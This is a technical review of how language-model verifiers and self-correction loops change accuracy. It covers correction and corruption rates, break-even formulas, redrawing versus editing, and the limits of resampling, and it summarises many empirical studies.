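This is positive only if the catch rate is more than twice the false rejection rate. The next table covers a generator that is 80% accurate, paired with each of four verifiers. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each of the three responses.

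| a | b | Verifier's accuracy | Flip | Redraw | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 86% | +6.0 | +9.6 | +2.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | −10.0 | +6.4 | +0.4 |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | −20.0 | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| 0% | 50% | 60% | −20.0 | +8.0 | 0.0 |

The verifier with 70% accuracy is less accurate than the generator but still helps when the generator redraws or edits. With a = b = 40%, the verifier is better than chance, but editing on its advice makes the outputs worse.

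The verifier in the last row is sound but rejects half of the right answers. It works well with redrawing but gives no gain with editing, because the generator spoils as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones. So the claim that a sound verifier is enough holds for editing only if the verifier also rejects few right answers, or if revision seldom spoils them.

### Verdicts and revisions in practice

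A verifier's error rates can depend heavily on how it checks answers. In *S²R* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B judged its own first answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems. When it solved each problem again and compared answers, it rejected 67.0% of wrong answers and 12.7% of right ones, a wrong-to-right ratio of 5.3. When it instead looked for faults in the existing answer, it rejected more of the wrong answers (78.2%) but also more of the right ones (22.7%), and the ratio fell to 3.4.

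Looking for faults caught more errors than solving the problem again, but it was less useful for revision. With the editing rates from the example above (q_w = 0.2 and q_c = 0.9), it would help only generators that are up to about 87% accurate, compared with 91% for solving again. Even these limits assume that the verifier's error rates stay the same for better generators, whose mistakes are often harder to spot.

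*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also separates the share of wrong answers a model flags from the share of right answers it leaves alone. It found that overall verification accuracy was a poor predictor of whether correction would work. The models could not reliably identify their correct answers, and over several rounds they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

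Running code can also produce false rejections. Some systems write their own tests by running a reference solution that is machine-written and may be wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem where the first solution passed the public and hidden tests but failed a test derived from an unreliable reference solution. *ExeCRE* discards tests from any reference whose estimated reliability is below 0.95, which greatly reduced the number of correct programs sent for revision. Some correct programs survive a needless revision, so γ is below b, but the revision still takes time.

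A well-designed verifier can fix many wrong answers while spoiling few right ones. *AMTFV* (2026), a method that uses tools to check mathematical answers, fixed 18.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.8% of right ones. At those rates, a round raises accuracy only if the model starts below 87%. One rival method fixed 9.4% and spoiled 3.7%, and another fixed 12.2% and spoiled 4.2%, so they help only below 72% and 74% respectively. A model that already gets 80% right would therefore gain accuracy with AMTFV and lose it with either rival, if the rates stayed the same for that model.

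### Fixing the old answer or starting again

Redrawing beat editing for all four verifiers in the table, but the editing rates were only an example. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on real models whose verifiers made mistakes.

The system has a memory of past errors. When the model gets a training question wrong, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, explains the mistake and writes a corrected solution. For a new question, the model writes an answer, and the system retrieves the most relevant entries from the memory. The model uses these entries to check its answer. If it rejects the answer, it writes a new one using the entries, without seeing the old answer.

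The best-controlled comparison tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model first released in 2022, on 500 arithmetic problems with large numbers. The model reached 64.0% accuracy when it wrote a fresh answer and 53.6% when it corrected the old one, with the same memory and checking method in both cases.

Li and colleagues also found that their method corrected 38.6% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong. A competing method, which repeatedly prompts the model to think more deeply, corrected 8.8% of wrong answers and made 14.0% of right ones wrong after four rounds. The break-even accuracies are about 90% and 39%, respectively. GPT-3.5 got 41% of these problems right without any checking, so the competing method's rates imply a small loss, and its reported accuracy was slightly lower, at 39.6%. This comparison is less even than the first because the competing method had no memory to draw on.

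In another test, the researchers randomly reversed a growing share of a perfect verifier's verdicts. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell more slowly when it regenerated its answers than when it used either of two methods that have the model reflect on its failure and try to correct it.

Li and colleagues suggest that explaining an error adds another step that can go wrong, which fits the formula. After a false rejection, the model has to explain a mistake that doesn't exist, and acting on that explanation is likely to spoil the answer, which lowers q_c. After a justified rejection, a bad explanation or seeing the old reasoning may lead the model to repeat its mistake, which lowers q_w.

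The result doesn't extend to all feedback. In the Blocksworld experiment by Stechly and colleagues, feedback from an exact checker that named the first error worked much better than blind redrawing. An accurate, specific message can raise q_w above its value for a fresh draw.

The arithmetic problems also suited regeneration unusually well. With perfect verdicts, GPT-3.5 solved 46.6% of the problems it had just failed by starting again, about the same as the 44.6% it scored on the full set when it saw the memory from the beginning. Regeneration will help less when a model's errors are mostly on questions it can't answer at all. The results also depended heavily on the memory. When the researchers built it without a teacher model, accuracy with perfect verdicts fell from 68.6% to 56.8%.

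### Repeating the round

If c and γ stay the same from round to round, the accounting identity also predicts what repetition will do. Let pₜ be the accuracy after t rounds. Right answers survive at a rate of 1 − γ and wrong ones become right at a rate of c, so

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)pₜ + c(1 − pₜ).

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches L = c/(c + γ), which is the break-even accuracy again. Each round multiplies the distance from L by 1 − c − γ. Yang and colleagues derive the general formula:

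pₜ = L − (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(L − p₀).

With c = 20% and γ = 5%, the limit is 80%. A generator that starts at 60% goes to 65%, then 68.75%, and on towards 80%. A generator that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%, then 85.6%, and ends up at 80% as well. The starting accuracy affects only the path. (This is for a loop that revises in every round. A loop that stops at the first acceptance has a different ceiling.)

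Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight sets of questions. They estimated c and γ from a single round of asking each question again, and the predicted curve closely matched the results of five real rounds. They also started Llama 3 8B at accuracies from 0 to 100% by giving it right or wrong first answers, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time.

With a perfect checker, γ = 0 and the formula becomes pₜ = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − p₀), whose limit is the 100% mentioned earlier. The researchers imitated such a checker by stopping revisions as soon as an answer was right, and the curve fitted that case too.

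The weak point is the assumption that the rates are constant. If some errors are easier to fix than others, the easy ones get fixed first and c falls. Suppose no correct answers are corrupted, half of the wrong answers have a 40% chance of being fixed in each round, and the other half have none. The first round fixes 20% of the errors. After five rounds, 54% of the errors would be left, compared with 33% if c had stayed at 20%, and more rounds could never reduce the share below 50%.

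Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama 3 8B, the only model for which they report this check. Their loop had no external verifier, so it turned easy correct answers into wrong ones as well as fixing them, which probably kept easy errors in the pool. A good verifier would keep easy answers from being changed once they were correct, so only the hard errors would remain. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task, which makes a constant c doubtful for code.

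In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) use the same model to derive a rule that another round should run only if c/γ is greater than p/(1 − p). They tested models on GSM8K, harder mathematics and multi-step everyday reasoning questions. Repeated self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. In these tests, the models that lost accuracy were those with a corruption rate above about 0.5%.

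That boundary is not a general standard. Zhang's 8-billion-parameter Llama spoiled 19% of its right answers and still gained 25 points because its initial accuracy was so low. A near-zero limit makes sense for models that already get most questions right. At 95% accuracy, a model that corrupts even 0.5% of its right answers must fix 9.5% of its errors just to break even.

Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. This cut GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower the score by at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. Preserving right answers only prevents a loss. To improve, a model must also fix wrong ones, which Liu and Meng think probably requires training.

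Zhang compared five instructions for revising BoolQ answers, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the first answer to strong encouragement to switch. Averaged over 11 models, all five lowered accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and pressing the models to switch increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

### Measuring a particular system

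Estimating p, a, b, q_w and q_c for a real system requires representative tasks with trustworthy labels, such as expert judgements or hidden tests that the loop never uses. Each task needs a record of whether the first answer was right, whether the verifier accepted it, and whether the answer was right after revision. Chen and colleagues obtain all the rates they need by having the model revise every answer once. They can then calculate how any rule for when to revise would have performed, without running the model again.

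Overall accuracy before and after a round is not enough to determine how many right answers the round spoiled. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after self-correction. As Reitich points out, the model could have spoiled anywhere from 8 to 17 right answers, depending on how many of its 9 wrong answers it fixed.

The sample also has to contain enough wrong answers. Suppose a generator is 95% accurate and a round fixes 20% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers. On 1,000 tasks, the round would make about 10 corrections and 9.5 corruptions. Chance could easily move the difference by eight or nine tasks in either direction, so the test could not show whether the round helps. Adding tasks that the generator often fails would give a better estimate of q_w, but p has to come from the normal mix of tasks.

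Changes in format can look like corrections. A scoring program usually marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in it, for example because the model ran out of space before finishing. If the second attempt ends properly, the score rises even if the model's reasoning is the same. Chen and colleagues separated such cases from real changes of answer. In the 12 combinations of model and task with many unreadable answers, format had a larger effect than content. For some combinations, changing the prompts and the space allowed for answers turned an apparent loss from revision into an apparent gain. In five smaller tests on two much larger models, revision appeared to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from cases in which both answers were readable.

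The correction and corruption rates depend on the combination of model, prompt, verifier and tasks. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each problem and a second model chose one. The baseline answer normally came first in the list. Shuffling the list raised the correction rate from about 26% to 35% and the corruption rate from 2% to 8%, although the candidates and the judge were the same. The judge had a strong tendency to choose the first answer, so the original order had led it to keep the baseline more often.

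A change in the mix of tasks can also make old measurements misleading. Reitich estimated c and γ from two batches of arithmetic problems and used them to predict Mistral's accuracy on a third, given Llama's solutions. When the third batch had the same mix of difficulties, the prediction was off by less than one percentage point on average. When its problems were all of one difficulty, the average error rose to about seven points, and using separate rates for each difficulty reduced it to about four.

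A verifier that decides when to revise should do better than either keeping every answer or revising every answer. Zhang reports that on BoolQ, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% after revising all of them, and 86.0% when a trained classifier chose which to revise. On Corr2Cause, another model scored 56.1% with its first answers and 83.7% after revising all of them, but it stayed at 56.1% with the classifier, which blocked the useful revisions. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that all the test questions were separate from the data used to build the classifiers.

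The break-even condition gives equal weight to spoiling a correct answer and fixing a wrong one. If breaking a working program does λ times as much harm as repairing a faulty one does good, the round is worthwhile only if c > λγp/(1 − p). For a generator that is 95% accurate and λ = 3, the multiplier on γ is 57 instead of 19, so with a corruption rate of just 2%, the round would do more harm than good even if it fixed every wrong answer.

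## Whether a model can check its own answers

The easiest verifier to set up is the generator itself, because it only needs a second prompt asking it to review its work. Early results looked promising, but better-controlled experiments in 2023 and 2024 mostly found that models lowered their scores when they revised their own answers. Results for newer models are mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the model was given for the check but not for the first attempt, such as an answer key, a better prompt or a set of files.

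### Self-Refine and the answer key

Self-Refine, a method that Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, has a model criticise its own output, use the criticism to rewrite it, and repeat. In one test the model had to write text using a list of given words, and its score rose from 44 to 67. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and Self-Refine's revisions then lowered the score to 75.1.

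Their main experiments were on reasoning. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again. As mentioned earlier, GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. After a second round, it fell to 178. Earlier papers had reported gains from much the same procedure, but their loops stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. With that rule, GPT-4's score rose to 195. Because the loop stopped at a right answer, the model never had a chance to change it to a wrong one, so the corruption rate was zero however badly the model judged its own work.

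On multiple-choice questions, an answer key can raise the score even of a model that only guesses. GPT-3.5 got 75.8% of a set of everyday-knowledge questions right, and two rounds of self-review with the key raised that to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix half of its errors in two attempts and reach 87.9%. Without the key, one round of self-review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy to 38.1%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to wrong options that look relevant and a prompt that pushes the model to change its answer.

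In debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. In one test on GSM8K, debate using nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues used flaws like these to explain why the published results conflicted. They call an experiment unrealistic if the loop uses information that a real user wouldn't have, such as the answer key, and unfair if the first answer comes from a needlessly weak prompt. Among the remaining studies, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks, except for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately. Models did correct themselves successfully with reliable outside feedback, or after fine-tuning on a large amount of data.

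### Newer models and easily checked problems

The models in those studies are long out of date, and some newer ones do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to revise their answers without outside information. Revision raised the models' average score on every benchmark.

The gains were largest on satisfiability puzzles, where the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires testing each condition. The table compares these puzzles with expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The correction rate c and corruption rate γ are calculated from the counts of changed answers that Stav and colleagues report.

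| Model | Puzzle accuracy | c | γ | Expert-question accuracy | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |

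On the puzzles, the models fixed at least half of their wrong answers and kept nearly all of their right ones, so they were clearly checking. On the expert questions, they abandoned more than half of their right answers, which looks more like guessing again than checking. Their scores on these questions rose only because they had so few right answers to lose. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell.

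Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with independent attempts that used the same amount of computation, so part of the gain may come from trying twice. Self-checking worked best on satisfiability puzzles, which a short external program can verify without error.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may fail to correct itself because it can't detect the error or because it can't fix an error it has detected. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake in each. In one solution, the model omits a word at the fourth step but still ends with all four words in the right order, so checking only the final answer would have missed the mistake.

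People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the exact step containing the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. When the models had to check each step separately and write out their reasoning, they were more likely to report mistakes in solutions with no mistakes.

The researchers then told a model where the first mistake was and had it continue from that point. This raised accuracy on all five tasks and turned few correct answers into wrong ones. They concluded that finding errors was the bottleneck. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models newer than GPT-4 also struggled to find mistakes in students' work, even when given a correct solution.

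In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer 709 four-option mathematics questions and then reconsider their answers. The models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they could tell to some extent which answers were wrong, but their accuracy hardly changed.

A model that reviews its own answers can lose accuracy even if it changes wrong answers at ten times the rate of right ones. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right, then changes 30% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. It changes six wrong answers, and if a third of those changes land on the right option, it gains two correct answers. It also changes 2.4 right answers, all of which become wrong, so its score falls slightly, from 80 to 79.6.

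Tao and colleagues next told each model only whether its answer was right or wrong. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than after unaided review. Much of the gain came from preserving correct answers, since the models kept 97 to 99.9% of them. When told an answer was wrong, they chose the right option only 17 to 41% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick from the other three options. GPT-4o, which gained the most, succeeded 33.4% of the time, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B succeeded about 17% of the time, presumably because they often repeated the rejected answer or chose another plausible wrong one.

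So these models had trouble fixing errors as well as finding them. The two studies are compatible, because Tyen and colleagues used easy tasks and gave the generator the location of the error, while Tao and colleagues gave it only a verdict. A generator that is given the location has much less of the repair left to do.

In runs of up to five passes, nearly all of the change came in the first revision. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points after one round of review. Paid annotators without special expertise, given the same instructions, improved from 83% to 88% on average. The models were told that the earlier answer was another annotator's and asked to agree or disagree, which may have encouraged them to switch. In a separate task of rating film reviews, a more neutral prompt reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

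Tao and colleagues argue that self-review can't reduce uncertainty about the answer, because the first answer came from the question and the model, and showing that answer to the model again adds no evidence. This seems too strong. Multiplying two large numbers adds no information either, yet people still find mistakes when they check their work. A second pass adds computation even when it adds no evidence, which may be why it helped on the satisfiability puzzles. In Tao and colleagues' results, reviewing the first answer beat answering again in one of ten combinations of model and objective task. In that case, Claude 3.5 went from 53.0% to 54.8% on questions about the order of events.

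### What training changed

Developers can also train a model to correct itself through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *AhaPro* (2026) cites SCoRe, a method that does this over several turns so that the model learns to revise. *S²R*, whose checking rates appeared in the previous section, also uses reinforcement learning to teach self-correction. The reward typically depends on whether the final answer matches a known one, so training still uses an external verifier, but the model has to work without it afterwards.

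Many recent models also check their work before they finish their first answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models trained for reasoning, but in only 1 to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A first answer that already includes self-correction leaves fewer errors for another round to find. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* similarly found that added correction methods helped reasoning models little and took a lot of time.

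A model can write "wait" without having noticed an error. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested this on OLMo-3, a model with publicly released training checkpoints. They took correct partial solutions, inserted one arithmetic error into copies of them, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| | After an error | After correct steps |
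|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

After training, the alarm went off more often both after errors and after correct steps. The gap between the two columns widened by more than the false alarm rate rose, so the model got better at telling errors from correct steps. But most steps in ordinary work are correct. If 5% of steps contain an error, about 13% of these alarms follow one, up from 11% before training. The other 87% are false alarms, and each could lead the model to abandon a correct line of reasoning.

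Kou and colleagues tested only inserted arithmetic errors, and they measured whether the model flagged an error but not whether it corrected it. They also found that the word "wait" usually comes from training data. Reinforcement learning started from a model that hardly used the word in 18 cases, and the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them, although accuracy rose by a median of 43 points across the 18. How often a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how well it checks itself.

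Correction and corruption rates are more direct evidence. In six combinations of model and task that Zhang examined closely, revision corrected 20.7 to 48.1% of wrong answers and corrupted 1.4 to 19.1% of right ones. Accuracy rose in all three combinations with reasoning-trained models, which had corruption rates between 3.3 and 4.2%.

The break-even condition still applies to such models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had similar rates on two tasks, but it gained 7.3 points on questions about cause and correlation, where it started at 64%, and lost slightly on GSM8K, where it started at 92.5%. (About half of its first attempts on GSM8K ran out of space, so the rates there are less certain.)

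### Errors that the generator and verifier share

When a model checks its own answer, it still has whatever misconception produced the mistake. Suppose a generator gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts all 80. Of the 20 wrong answers, the verifier accepts all those that come from a misconception it shares with the generator, and 20% of the rest.

- No shared misconceptions: it accepts 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong answers, so 95% of accepted answers are right.
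- Misconceptions shared on half of the errors: it accepts 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 wrong answers, so 87% are right.

The verifier spots unfamiliar mistakes equally well in both cases, but its false acceptance rate is 20% in the first and 60% in the second.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models for this effect on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to general science. The models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a smaller Llama 3), and answers from other families. The researchers measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. This is the most that redrawing answers until the verifier accepts one could add to accuracy.

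Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by an average of 35.4%. It also increased the gain when they verified other families' answers and reduced the gain when they checked their own.

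The researchers also measured similarity directly, by how probable a verifier found the generator's text. Across families, a one-unit increase in similarity was associated with a 0.459 rise in the false acceptance rate and a 0.183 fall in verifier gain. Within families, the false acceptance rate also rose with similarity (by 0.238 per unit), but verifier gain did not fall (+0.043).

Verifiers helped most with logic puzzles and school mathematics. They helped less with factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

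The three arrangements are hard to compare because the generator changes along with its relationship to the verifier. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker generators, which leave more room for improvement. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a gain of 17.5 points with a generator that is right 70% of the time, but only 3.3 points with one that is right 95% of the time. Strong generators also make subtler mistakes, which could raise false acceptances even if the generator and verifier share no misconceptions. The similarity results suggest that shared errors are probably part of the explanation, but they don't show how large a part.

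### The same model with files, tools and ten attempts

The best case for using one model as both generator and verifier comes from *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the revision study). The tasks were long pieces of office work, such as reports, spreadsheets and code changes, that no simple test could check. A model attempted each task ten times, and the same model then acted as verifier, with access to the source files and tools but not to the grading rules.

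VeriHarness splits the checking into narrower jobs. One copy of the model finds points on which the attempts disagree and searches the files for evidence to settle them. Another tries to disprove the points on which all the attempts agree. A fresh copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it.

In the researchers' example, two attempts report a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and one reports 120 million. The first copy finds that the 100 million came from a draft that a final report replaced. The second finds that the accounts are in euros, so all three attempts gave the wrong currency.

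The researchers tested the system on five sets of tasks. The figures are average scores.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Same, with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

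Reading the attempts and picking one added almost nothing, which matches older results on self-review. Access to files and tools produced about half of the gain from selection. The division of labour and written checklists of common faults produced the rest. Revision brought the total gain to 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude.

This isn't self-correction as defined here, because the files are outside information. The same model made and checked the attempts, but when checking, it had a specific question to answer from evidence it had overlooked or misread in the attempts. Making several attempts also reveals alternatives that a single attempt would not. On one set of tasks, when Claude's attempts disagreed on a point, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

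Errors shared across attempts remained hard to catch. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. On tasks where the attempts gave the same answer, VeriHarness's choice scored only 0.6 points above the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points where they disagreed. The copy that challenged agreed values never rejected a correct one, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step.

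Better checklists helped with this. The model wrote its own from graders' comments on failed practice tasks, and scores on new tasks rose by 11.0 and 5.7 points on two benchmarks compared with no checklist. On both benchmarks, the model's checklists came to include a warning that a recalculation matching the other attempts is not confirmation. The graders' comments were also outside information, which the verifier received through the checklists.

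### An experiment that could settle it

The main open question is whether a verifier from another model family does better because it makes different mistakes from the generator or because the comparisons have paired strong verifiers with weak generators. Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested only verifiers that matched the generator, but they released about 26,000 attempts by Gemini and Claude on the same tasks. Each model could check both sets with the same tools and checklists, without generating new attempts. The two models' average scores are only 2.4 points apart, so neither set would be much easier to improve.

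If Claude were the better verifier for both sets, the likely explanation would be that it is the stronger model. If each model did better than the other on the attempts it hadn't written, the likely explanation would be that a model makes the same errors when checking as when answering. The values on which all ten attempts agree would be the most informative, because a verifier from a second model family should help most there if its mistakes are different.

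Researchers need another comparison to find out whether a model can usefully review its own work without outside information. They would have to give current models the best first prompt they can write, then compare self-review with longer reasoning before the first answer and with a majority vote over independent attempts, using the same amount of computation for each. Self-review would be worth using on its own only if it beat both alternatives on problems that a short program can't check.

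## Whether repeated rounds remove a verifier's errors or build them up

More rounds give the generator more chances to find a right answer and the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. If the generator draws a new answer after each rejection, extra rounds can bring accuracy close to a limit set by the verifier's error rates, but not past it. If the generator instead revises its answer using the verifier's comments, or the verifier guides every step of an answer, the verifier's errors can also build up.

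### The ceiling on accepted answers

Suppose the loop discards each rejected answer, draws a new one, and returns the first that the verifier accepts. Each draw is both right and accepted with probability (1 − b)p, and both wrong and accepted with probability a(1 − p). Earlier draws have no effect on later ones, so the chance that the returned answer is right is

(1 − b)p / ((1 − b)p + a(1 − p)).

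The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more answers can't raise the result. With a = b = 5%, the ceiling is 95% for a generator that is right half the time, 68% for one that is right 10% of the time, and 16% for one that is right 1% of the time. Reaching 90% with the weakest of these generators requires a verifier that accepts only about one in 1,000 wrong answers.

The ceiling, written as odds, is p/(1 − p) multiplied by (1 − b)/a. Raising b from 5% to 50% roughly halves the odds, while lowering a from 5% to 0.1% multiplies them by 50. A verifier that is merely better than chance helps only a little. With a = b = 40%, a single redraw raises an 80% generator's accuracy by 3.2 points, and redrawing until the verifier accepts raises it by 5.7 points in total.

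False acceptances also make a loop look efficient. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of draws is 1/s, where s is the share of all draws that the verifier accepts. With p = 1% and a = b = 5%, s is 5.9%, so the loop stops after 17 draws on average, but 84% of the answers it returns are wrong. With a sound verifier and the same b, the loop would take 105 draws on average.

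With a limit of N draws, the loop may return nothing. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of returning a right answer is then the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one draw. The next table applies this formula to the same weak generator.

| Draws allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Right answer if a = 0 |
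|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 83.7% | 0.2% | 61.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.1% | 83.9% | 0% | almost 100% |

With ten draws, the flawed verifier finds nearly as many right answers as a sound one, because a false acceptance usually ends a search that would have failed anyway. By 100 draws, drawing more no longer helps it find more right answers. A trial with few draws can therefore make a verifier look adequate when it would fail with many. The comparison also treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, which is often untrue.

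### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) were the first to state this limit clearly for language models, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. From each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 per task on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to determine which programs were really correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

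Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For several models, accuracy among the passing programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could make them match GPT-4o.

The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each wrong program that the verifier accepted. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. At a high enough penalty, the best policy was to make no attempts.

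The ceiling formula, in which the tenth draw is as reliable as the first, still holds for a single problem, but a real set of tasks mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose p = 50% for half of the problems and 0.1% for the other half, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The loop soon finishes most of the easy problems, so later acceptances come mainly from the hard ones.

| Accepted on draw | Share that are right |
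|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 4% |

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has a more than 80% chance of being right. In this example, the loop should stop after two draws. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs rose steeply with extra attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they had no explanation for the difference.

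Iyengar's results seem to contradict those of Stroebl and colleagues because the two papers use different denominators. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which is a. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose Vicuna is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. Out of 100 programs from each, the tests would accept about one wrong program and ten right ones from Vicuna, and about three wrong and 90 right from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its passing programs are still more reliable.

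### Asking the same judge again

Checking each answer several times and taking a majority vote can raise the ceiling, and it works very well if the verdicts are independent, as the earlier calculation with 101 checkers showed. Repeated verdicts on the same answer usually aren't independent, because whatever made a wrong answer convincing the first time is still there the second time.

Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability, q, that a call to the verifier accepts it. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly every answer with q above one-half and rejects nearly every answer below it. Suppose 60% of wrong answers have a q of 75% and the rest have a q of 5%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but the majority vote accepts 60%. If the verifier always accepts the same 90% of right answers and always rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't change its verdicts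 on them. With p = 40%, voting therefore lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

Voting can raise the ceiling even when it increases false acceptances. If every right answer instead has a q of 60%, a large majority vote accepts almost all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. In general, extra calls lower the ceiling if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

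Both outcomes occur in practice. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls, using published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, voting raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The share of problems solved hardly changed, although voting used nine times as many verdicts. On GPQA, the set of science questions, voting cut false acceptances by a quarter, and with 64 candidate answers per question it raised the share solved by 4.8 points.

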